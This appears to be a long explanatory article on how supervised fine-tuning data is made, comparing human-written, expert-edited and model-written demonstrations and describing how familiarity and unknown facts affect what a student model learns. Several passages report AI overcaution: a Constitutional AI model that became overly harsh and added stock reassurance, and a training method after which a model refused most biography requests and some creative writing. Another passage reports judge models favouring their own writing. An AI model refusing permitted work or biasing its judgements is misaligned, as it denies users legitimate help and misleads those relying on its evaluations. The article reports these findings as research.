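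Japanese SFT improved writing and role play but did little for knowledge of Japan. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on tests of Japanese understanding barely changed. A version with further pretraining on Japanese text did much better on those tests, and on questions about Japanese history and manners. PLLuM's developers saw the same pattern in Polish. Translated English prompts are especially unlikely to add this knowledge, since few of their writers would have asked about Japanese customs.

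### Experts correct model drafts

If a model's answers are mostly good, people can correct them instead of writing new ones. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its business-oriented model, describes this process. A model wrote the prompts and two answers to each. Annotators rated both answers and improved the better one if it fell short of the top rating. This comes close to the model-human combination missing from the twelve datasets in the first section, since a model writes the prompt and a person finishes the answer.

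Cohere used the improved answers as SFT demonstrations. It also used them, along with the ratings, as comparisons for preference training and for its reward model. The same annotators' standards therefore shaped both stages, which should make preference training less likely to undo what SFT taught, as it did with PLLuM's e-mails. Cohere kept some fully human-written answers for prompts on which its models did badly. It didn't report how much the corrections improved the final model.

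Editing usually leaves much of the draft in place. For *Beemo* (2024), a benchmark of edited machine-written text, 25 experienced editors checked facts, removed invented claims and improved the style. Their guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each answer. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a model that was trained to imitate human edits but often returned the draft unchanged. The developers suspect that it learned to copy because people's edits kept most of the original tokens. A corrected demonstration can therefore be accurate and still teach the model trained on it much of the drafting model's style.

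Editors can also trust a draft too much. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some model drafts directly, and revised others by instructing a model. The drafts were generally accurate, but the doctors sometimes relied on them when they shouldn't have. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors.

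The doctors often edited generic answers to fit local practice and patients' expectations, and this was one of their main types of edit. Such knowledge is a large part of what experts add, but using it can make an answer a worse training example if the model had no way of knowing it.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in medical notes from 30,000 patient visits. A commercial AI tool had drafted each note and a clinician had edited it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input didn't support. Such an addition could be correct, since a doctor might add a recent blood test that the model had never seen. But a student model trained on that note learns to make up blood test results that aren't in its input.

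Because real edits of this kind aren't public, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 simulate them. It edited models' draft summaries of 5,821 hospital stays to match clinicians' summaries. Students trained on all the edits wrote summaries more like the clinicians' but included more unsupported content. The researchers then reversed edits that the patient's records didn't support or that only reflected one clinician's style. Students trained on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement and mostly wrote only what the records supported.

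People can also correct a few answers and have a model apply the same changes to many more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this method for the SFT data DeepSeek added after R1-Zero's reasoning proved hard to read. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model then rewrote more of it, using their versions as examples, and people checked the results.

### People write the principles

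People can guide many more answers by writing down what makes a good answer and having a model revise answers to match. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* to train a model to handle harmful requests without being evasive. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts intended to draw out harmful answers.

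Suppose someone asks the model for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. The researchers then tell the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, the researchers tell it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against getting into the neighbour's wifi.

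The researchers wrote 16 pairs of instructions, called principles. The model revised its answer to each harmful prompt four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. This produced about 731,000 revised answers from 182,831 prompts. The researchers then trained a pretrained model on all of the revised answers, along with ordinary answers from the helpful model to keep the new model useful.

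The method still relied on people to write the principles, 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and all 135,296 of the ordinary ones, and to make the comparisons used to train the starting model.

Crowd workers judged the resulting SFT model less harmful than the helpful RLHF model, but more harmful than a model trained with RLHF on human judgements of harm. They judged it less helpful than both RLHF models. Reinforcement learning then made it much less harmful. This fits the purpose Bai and colleagues give for the SFT stage, which was to make suitable answers common enough that reinforcement learning would need less exploration.

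The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the criticism and asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. Using more principles didn't noticeably reduce harm scores, but it made the revisions more varied, which the team expected to help with exploration.

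OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a later version that teaches the student the rules themselves. OpenAI adds human-written safety rules to a prompt so that a model refers to them in its reasoning before it answers. A second model with access to the rules filters the results, so no person writes or labels the answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and trains the student on the reasoning and the answer, so the student has to recall the relevant rule.

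Written rules can be easier to revise than a large collection of answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to choose between complying and refusing. The new instructions added a middle option, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details. Once the rules and instructions had changed, models could write the new demonstrations, whereas people would have had to reconsider each old answer.

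### People write the grading criteria

Developers can also leave the models' answers unchanged and use human-written criteria to choose between them. These lists of criteria are called rubrics. If a rubric has criteria with weights *w_i*, and *b_i* is 1 when an answer meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the rent letter, a housing lawyer might write three criteria: the answer includes a ready-to-send letter (weight 3), every law it cites is real (weight 5), and it offers the landlord something in return for a smaller increase (weight 2).

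| Answer | Ready to send | No invented law | Makes an offer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polite request for a discussion | Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| B: list of things to check in the lease | No | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| C: persuasive letter citing an invented law | Yes | No | No | 0.3 |
| D: offer of a longer lease | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |

C comes last because the rubric tells the judge to check the law, but the judge still needs a way to find out whether the law exists.

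Experts have written rubrics on a large scale, mainly for testing models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations. Because this is expensive, many developers have models write rubrics instead. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of human-written ones but missed their detailed clinical criteria.

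Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *RubricHub* how rubrics can select demonstrations, although models wrote the rubrics in their experiment. Several models answered each prompt. The team kept the highest-scoring answer, or dropped the prompt if no answer reached a minimum score. They trained Qwen3 14B on 30,000 of these examples and then used rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a separate run for each subject.

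| Test | Base model | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 22.8 | 44.4 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (general chat) | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| CreateWriting v3 (creative writing) | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 38.8 | 45.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |

Starting with SFT raised scores by about 3 to 9 points on every test except GPQA, where it made almost no difference. This is unusually direct evidence on SFT before reinforcement learning for tasks such as chat and writing. However, Li and colleagues didn't train a model on randomly chosen answers, so the results don't show how much the rubrics improved the SFT data.

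A rubric can guide each step an agent takes. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent proposes several actions at a time, and a judge model uses a rubric to choose one. The developers keep the whole attempt for training only if it also passes a final automatic check.

Selecting examples by rubric can still produce a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a research assistant, sampled new answers from its SFT model and kept those that did well on rubrics and citations. Training on these answers improved the SFT model's results before reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning worked better from the original SFT model, so the final version started from that model.

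### Noise and bias in demonstrations

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model feedback is that human data has high noise and low bias, meaning that individual judgements vary a lot but don't all lean the same way. Synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias, so it is consistent, but any fault tends to appear throughout.

The rule is about preferences, and noise affects demonstrations differently. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and annotators randomly click the wrong button 10% of the time. The recorded preference for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. With enough comparisons, the reward model still learns that A is better, but by a smaller margin.

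Mistakes in demonstrations don't cancel out the way they can in comparisons. If 10% of the answers are careless, training on more data of the same kind only brings the model closer to giving careless answers 10% of the time. Noise therefore does more harm in demonstrations than in comparisons, at least until RLHF begins.

With the earlier formula, a β of 1 and a one-point reward advantage for careful answers, RLHF then reduces the share of careless answers from 10% to about 4%. If the demonstrations share a fault that the student then makes 99% of the time, RLHF with the same β and reward advantage reduces that share only to about 97%, even assuming the reward model recognizes the fault. So the second half of the rule, that bias is the main danger in synthetic data, may matter even more for demonstrations than for preferences.

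An experiment with proof-checking models suggests that such bias is hard to filter out. For *ProofVerifier* (2026), the developers tried SFT on models' reasoning about whether proofs were correct, using only cases in which the models agreed. This should have removed many random errors, but the student's reasoning got worse. The developers think the student probably learned superficial habits from its teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini. They dropped SFT and began with reinforcement learning instead.

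The rule's other half, that human data has low bias, is less reliable for demonstrations. PLLuM's guidelines deliberately gave its annotators a common style, and annotators who edit drafts from one model may all keep that model's habits. The clinicians' unsupported additions were also systematic. They came from a difference between what the doctors and the model could see, so hiring more doctors would not have removed them.

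A model can use written principles or a rubric to apply one person's judgement consistently to thousands of answers. This reduces noise, but a poorly worded principle can cause the same fault in all of them. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw something similar when they used principles to generate preferences for reinforcement learning. With too much training, the model became overly harsh about harmful requests and often added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

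## Whether people or models now write the better answers

People who favour human-written demonstrations and people who favour model-written ones disagree first on the factual question of who writes the better answer to a given prompt. Meta's check of 180 answers for Llama 2 was an early attempt to find out. Researchers have since compared models with better-qualified writers, given those writers more time, and usually hidden the source of each answer from the judges. These comparisons measure only the quality of the answers, and a student model may still learn less from the better answer, for instance because the text is less familiar to it.

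### Medical answers

For HealthBench, its test of medical conversations, OpenAI had physicians write answers as well as grading criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024, doctors writing alone scored lower than the models of the time, and doctors who edited those models' answers could improve them. By April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians' answers.

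OpenAI warned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so a low score may reflect an unfamiliar format more than poor medical judgement. That caveat matters less to a developer who needs demonstrations, because those have to be chat-style answers too. Training the doctors first, as PLLuM trained its annotators, might have raised their scores.

Doctors had better conditions in a later comparison, HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The benchmark covers consultations, medical writing and research questions. The physicians who wrote the comparison answers had unlimited time and internet access, and each worked within their own specialty without help from AI. At least three physicians wrote and reviewed the criteria for each example, according to the benchmark's abstract as reproduced by Wizwand. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT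 for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0 and the physicians 43.7.

The choice of examples probably put the model at a disadvantage. OpenAI deliberately included more conversations that were difficult for its recent models, and about a third came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses. But OpenAI designed both tests and sells the product that won. The conversations also cover only what doctors ask a chatbot, which is part of medical work.

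The change between 2024 and 2025 matters to anyone buying expert demonstrations. In September 2024, the best medical examples would have come from doctors correcting a model's drafts. Seven months later, a developer could get better answers from a newer model than from an unaided doctor, so SFT on unaided doctors' answers would have trained the student to imitate the weaker source.

The models available as teachers keep improving, so an expert dataset that takes a year to collect may be out of date by the time it is ready. The doctors' criteria have stayed useful longer than their answers, because OpenAI could use them to score new models as they appeared. The doctors also did better in some cases, which average scores hide. A developer can test a model first and pay experts to write only where it does badly, as Cohere did for Command A.

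### Professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues made a broader comparison at OpenAI in *GDPval* (2025). They recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and editors, with an average of 14 years' experience. Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task and supplied the finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The experts estimated that a task took about seven hours on average, and colleagues checked these estimates. The models were therefore compared with much more careful work than an annotator's quick answer.

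For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the expert's work with the models'. The work was unlabeled, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its name.

In 2025, the graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Slides presenting *GDPval* at a 2026 conference put the best model at roughly 74%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed these scores:

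| Model | Better than or equal to the expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Because ties count in the model's favour, a score of 50% doesn't mean equal quality. If graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the model would score 60%. GPT-5.5 scored well above that, and graders judged the expert's version strictly better only about 15% of the time.

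Models have improved since then, but OpenAI's next published figures no longer compared them with people. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings on GDPval-AA, a variant of the test, that only rank models against one another. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, so by the standard formula for such ratings it should win about four in five comparisons between the two.

Individual judgements in GDPval are noisy, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time. When a second group of experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human, they thought the model's version was better in 23% of cases. Most often, they judged the model's work usable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, and about 3% were "catastrophic," a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to a customer.

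SFT would also teach these rare failures, so a developer using model-written answers has to find and remove them, even when the models usually write better answers than experts.

The tasks also suited the models in some ways. The prompts contained everything needed to do the work, whereas real clients leave things out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. Models' win rates were highest on tasks that took people less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The researchers left out work that depends on specialized company software, extensive unwritten knowledge or talking to other people.

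### Creative writing

Fiction can't be checked against a list of required facts, and a clear, well-organized answer can still be dull. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers with models at imitating 50 well-known authors. Nearly all the writers had completed or were taking a master's in creative writing at a leading American programme. They could choose which author to imitate, had no time limit, and earned $75 for each excerpt of 200 to 450 words.

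Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what should happen in the excerpt. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024.

The same 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, and 131 college-educated people recruited online acted as lay judges. Nobody told either group whether a person or a model had written an excerpt. Three experts and five lay judges compared each pair. The experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time.

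Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of 30 living authors. They split each book into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. The description became the prompt and the author's passage became the answer, so nobody had to write new examples by hand. After this training, the experts' preference reversed, and they chose the AI's writing 62% of the time.

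This study offers some support for both human and model-written demonstrations. The trained writers judged the model's imitations to be better than those the group had written, but the model needed SFT on some of the best human prose available to write them. The model also had an advantage because it trained on an average of 583 times as much text as the instructions contained. The study gave the writers only the 20 passages, though they may have known the books well.

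The excerpts were too short to show whether a model can sustain a plot or develop a character, and a model that can imitate a voice may not be able to find an original one. A current model might do much better from instructions alone than the 2024 models did.

The experiment also raises doubts about using experts to check model drafts. In interviews afterwards, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing.

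### How length and polish sway judges

The lay judges in the creative writing study preferred the AI's writing throughout, even when the experts strongly preferred the human version. The two groups' written reasons help explain the difference. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often chose the text that was "easier to follow," while the experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. A developer who hired only the lay judges would have concluded that models in 2024 already wrote better fiction than trained writers.

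General readers' preferences matter if the finished model will write for them. But lay judges can more easily miss problems that take expertise to notice, such as a cliché in a story or an invented law in a persuasive letter.

Length can affect the result even when judges use fixed criteria. Suppose a doctor answers a patient in four sentences and meets five of ten equally weighted criteria, the five that matter most to this patient. A model writes a page and meets eight. The doctor scores 0.5 and the model 0.8, although the patient might find the doctor's answer more useful. Unless one of the criteria penalizes unnecessary detail, adding more points can't lower the score.

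OpenAI now adjusts for length, and its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, gives the model's adjusted HealthBench Professional score as 63.4%. That figure may not be on the same scale as the physicians' 43.7, so it isn't safe to subtract one from the other.

In GDPval, good layout may have helped the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that GPT-5 scored 36% on spreadsheets and 49% on a group of other formats, much higher than on plain text. The article suggests that neat formatting and strong visuals won points even when the content was no better. Patwardhan and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations and may have been harder for the models.

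Another of their experiments shows how closely polish and quality are connected. GPT-5 often produced PDFs with stray black squares in the text. The researchers told the model to check its work for errors, look at each page as an image and avoid unnecessary words. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from more accurate content. A client would also have good reason to reject a document with black squares in the text, so not every effect of formatting is a bias.

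Using models as judges can also bias the comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that models recognize their own writing and favour it. If a developer uses one model to write answers and a closely related model to compare them with human ones, the judge could favour the model's answers even if they are no better.

These biases can carry over into RLHF, because a reward model trained on such judgements will also favour long, tidy answers.

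### Where experts still add something

Models now usually write better answers than professionals when the request is complete, the result is a document or a chat answer, and the work would take a person a few hours at most. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and is strongest for medical questions and office work. Most SFT prompts are shorter and simpler than GDPval's, so paying people to answer ordinary requests from scratch is hard to justify on quality alone.

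Models may also be starting to write better feedback on research papers than people do. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) describes a Harvard experiment that compared comments written by Claude with reports from paid experts. The main judge, the AI model GPT-5.5, favoured Claude's comments, as did former journal editors. However, the papers' authors rated most of the human reports highly.

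Experts add more when the best answer includes something the user didn't ask for. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that sells human-written data, gives an example. A client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but didn't warn her that she would lose the tax break if the sale were delayed past the end of August 2027, because by then she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years.

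A tax adviser could add that warning in one sentence, and the corrected answer would make a much better demonstration. Hiring the adviser to write the whole answer would gain little, since the agent had already done the rest correctly. A small correction can also help with local customs, like the Polish e-mail rules.

In creative writing, the best evidence still favours trained writers over models that have only been prompted, but it comes from tests of 2024 models. Published books are also a strong source of answers, and they are already written. Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't compare the models with the original authors, because judges might have recognized the passages.

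For the most difficult work, there is often no human result to compare with. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on demanding tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored only 12%. Its answers would make poor demonstrations for most of those tasks, but the score doesn't establish whether an expert would do better under the same conditions. Lambert nevertheless expects people to remain essential at the limits of what models can do, partly because someone has to establish which answers are correct.

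Models can also score low because the work has little to do with writing. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* (2025), the lowest GDPval scores were 17% for industrial engineers and for film and video editors, and 2% for audio and video technicians. Experts in those fields could clearly produce better work than the models of the time, but much of it would be edited video or sound, which a text-only demonstration can't contain.

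## Whether the better answer is also the better one to learn from

Judges who compare expert and model answers rate how well each answer reads. SFT raises the probability of each token in the answer, so its effect also depends on what the student model would already have written. An excellent answer may rely on facts the student never learned, skip steps it can't fill in, or use phrasing it would almost never produce. The student may then copy the answer's style and wording without gaining the ability behind it, and may get worse at things it could already do.

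### Measuring how familiar an answer is

Researchers usually measure familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token of the answer. A perplexity of 5 means that each token was on average about as hard to predict as a choice among five equally likely tokens.

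Suppose the question is "A jacket costs $40. What does it cost at 25% off?" The table shows two correct answers, with an invented probability for each word. It treats each word as one token and ignores punctuation.

| Answer | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It now costs $30." | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| "Knock off ten: $30." | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 5 |

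With four words, the perplexity is 1 divided by the fourth root of the product. A reader might prefer the second answer because it explains the calculation. But the word "Knock" alone adds 3.9 to the SFT loss, more than the 2.8 added by all four words of the first answer. Much of the training would go into teaching the student this phrasing instead of how to work out a discount.

### Human and model answers to the same questions

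In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) tested whether an answer's familiarity to the model being trained helps explain why model-written answers often train better models than human-written ones. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 answer the questions in five datasets that already contained human solutions or explanations. They then fine-tuned two chat models on each set of answers, using 1,000 examples for mathematics and common sense and fewer for coding. The table shows accuracy on new questions from the same dataset.

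| Task | Student | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral 7B | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 13B | 36.4% | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | Mistral 7B | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Algebra (MATH) | Llama 2 13B | 12.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| Common sense (ECQA) | Mistral 7B | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
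| Common sense (ECQA) | Llama 2 13B | 63.1% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Coding (MBPP) | Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| Coding (MBPP) | Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | Mistral 7B | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | Llama 2 13B | 14.6% | 15.9% | 14.0% |

Training on human answers gave worse results in every comparison but one, although the difference was often small for Llama. It also did more damage to other skills. Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. Training on human algebra solutions lowered this to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same algebra problems raised it to 55.3%.

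Both students assigned lower perplexity to the model-written answers than to the human ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is partly because language models are pretrained on similar data and so develop similar tendencies.

The model answers also contained more detail, and GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones. But detail can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's algebra score fell from 30.2% to 23.9% when it was trained on even longer step-by-step solutions from GPT-4.

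To separate the effect of wording from that of content, the researchers had the teachers paraphrase their own answers and compared low-perplexity versions with high-perplexity ones. With GPT-4 as the teacher, Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K after training on answers with an average perplexity of 2.2, and 54.7% after training on answers with an average of 5.6. On algebra problems, the scores were 30.3% and 23.1%. The effect on common-sense questions was small.

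Familiar wording explains only part of the advantage. Even GPT-4's unfamiliar paraphrases trained a much better GSM8K model than the human solutions did, so the content or layout of GPT-4's answers probably helped too. The human solutions were also terse and textbook-style, and trained annotators writing for a chatbot might have done better.

Perplexity can be a misleading measure of how close an answer is to what the student would write. A repetitive answer gets a low perplexity because each sentence makes the next one easy to predict, even if the student would never answer that way. An answer that makes the student's usual points in other words can get a high one. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) proposes a correction called self-aligned perplexity. The student first answers some questions. To score a candidate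 answer to a different question, the researchers add one of the student's answers to the prompt as an example of style, then calculate perplexity as before. This raises the perplexity of candidates written in a very different style.

In one test, Mistral scored 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step solutions and 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers. Self-aligned perplexity correctly predicted the better set, since it was lower for the step-by-step solutions (2.26) than for Claude's answers (2.45). Ordinary perplexity gave the wrong prediction because it was lower for Claude's answers (1.96, compared with 2.09).

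The measure needs only a small sample, so a developer can compare several teachers and instructions before paying for a full dataset. Ren and colleagues used 50 examples from each answer-generation method to choose a method for each of three students on 16 tasks. The students' accuracy averaged 64.2% with the chosen methods, compared with 63.0% across all methods and about 63.5% with Claude's direct answers every time. The advantage over the average method grew to 3.5 points on tasks where extra training data made a large difference.

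### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, had 20 teacher models answer the same 100,000 prompts and trained five small base models, the students, on the answers. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 9B was better than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student. Students also tended to do well with teachers from their own family. Gemma 2 2B learned best from its own instruction-tuned version, even though much stronger teachers were available.

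GPT-4 did worst in a separate comparison of seven teachers. A student trained on its answers averaged 5.7% on two chat tests, compared with 16.2% for a student trained on Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4 gave shorter answers, and the judge model scored shorter answers lower. If so, the low average reflects the judge's bias toward length more than how well the student learned.

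They also propose a way to choose a teacher without training a student on each one. Their measure combines a score for the quality of a teacher's answers with the student's average loss on them, so that good answers count for less when they are unfamiliar to the student. It predicted the results better than almost all the measures they compared it with, including quality alone.

A developer can also choose the answer separately for each prompt. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, which collects answers from several models and keeps the one to which the student model, before fine-tuning, gives the highest probability. The researchers tested it on about 80,800 problems in mathematics, code and logic. They collected answers from six teacher models and removed the wrong ones before selecting among the rest.

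Mistral 7B averaged 36.3% when trained on the answers GRAPE chose. It averaged 32.7% when trained only on answers from the strongest teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, and the same when trained on three times as many randomly chosen answers. Across the four students, GRAPE's largest gain over using only the strongest teacher's answers was 13.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues also applied GRAPE to existing answers from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 projects. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the selected answers beat the published Tülu 3 SFT model by 3.5 points, with a third of the data and half as many epochs.

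GRAPE works at least partly because its candidates are already good. In the controlled test every answer had passed a check, and in the second test many had won earlier comparisons. If some candidates are wrong, the student model may assign a higher probability to a common mistake than to the correct answer. The rule can also fail with long reasoning, as *The Signal is in the Steps* reported.

### Facts the student doesn't know

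Unfamiliar facts can do more harm than unfamiliar wording. Suppose a demonstration correctly names the founder of a small museum that the student's pretraining data barely mentioned. SFT then trains the student to produce a name it had no basis for. The student may learn who founded this museum, but it may also learn to give a name confidently whenever someone asks about an obscure museum.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2. They asked the base model each factual question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and grouped the facts by how reliably it answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on one group at a time and tested it on other facts. The last column covers only test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly.

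| Base model's answers to the training questions | Accuracy, stopping early | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Reliably known facts after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Correct with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in occasional random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never correct | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the questions it had previously answered reliably wrong. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping after 5 to 10 epochs avoided most of the damage. The best training facts were those the model got right only some of the time, and it learned less from facts it already knew perfectly.

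Training on more accurate demonstrations can even make a model less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write short biographies with and without retrieved documents. With the documents, 55.4% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without them. But a model trained on the document-based biographies scored 35.7%, while one trained on the unaided biographies scored 37.9%. When the researchers used DPO to make the model prefer the document-based biographies to its own, its score fell to 23.5%.

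They then compared human and model answers directly, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a volunteer-written dataset. The table includes results after a standard round of DPO.

| SFT answers | Correct claims in biographies after SFT | Correct claims after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| The base model's own | 48.5% | not tested |
| The model's own for factual prompts, human for the rest | 49.5% | 46.3% |

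The model followed instructions slightly better after training on human answers than after training on its own. Training on the mixture kept this benefit and produced a more accurate model, and most of the accuracy advantage remained after DPO.

A newer test casts doubt on this remedy but supports the explanation behind it. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) repeated FLAME's SFT method with Qwen3 4B and found no improvement over training on human answers. A base model's own answers can contain false claims, so they don't reliably show what it knows.

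Their alternative keeps the human answer except for claims the student can't reliably recall. A stronger model splits the answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each one. The student answers every question twice. The claim stays if the student recalls it in response to at least two of the questions and contradicts it in response to no more than two. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the other claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

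On 500 requests for biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% with the original human answers to 56.2%. But the model declined 252 requests, up from 4, and its total number of supported claims fell by about half. It also refused some creative writing tasks. The method therefore made the model much more cautious, but not necessarily more knowledgeable.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. Of the trained model's biographical claims, 51.8% were supported when all the training claims were known, 39.5% when half were known, and 39.1% when none were. Even a moderate share of unfamiliar facts may be enough to cause the problem.

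Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on new facts makes models hallucinate. One explanation is that SFT teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) that new facts also interfere with similar ones the model has stored. They taught a Qwen model which countries 10,000 invented places were in. Its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the invented places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena," but by only 2.1 points when the names were random codes. The model knew neither set beforehand, so a learned habit of guessing can't explain the difference.

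The two explanations are compatible because the studies measured different errors. Kaplan's team counted correct answers that the model lost, while Becker's team counted false claims about anyone the model was asked to describe. The remedies also differ. Kaplan's team added a penalty for moving away from an early copy of the model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. In their main experiment, this cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

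Like PLLuM's results, these findings weaken the case for hiring experts to supply missing facts. Becker's team thinks further pretraining or retrieved documents are better ways to add knowledge. An expert can still write a demonstration that uses a new fact if the prompt includes the source, because the student then learns to read the source instead of making something up.

### Training on text closer to the student's own

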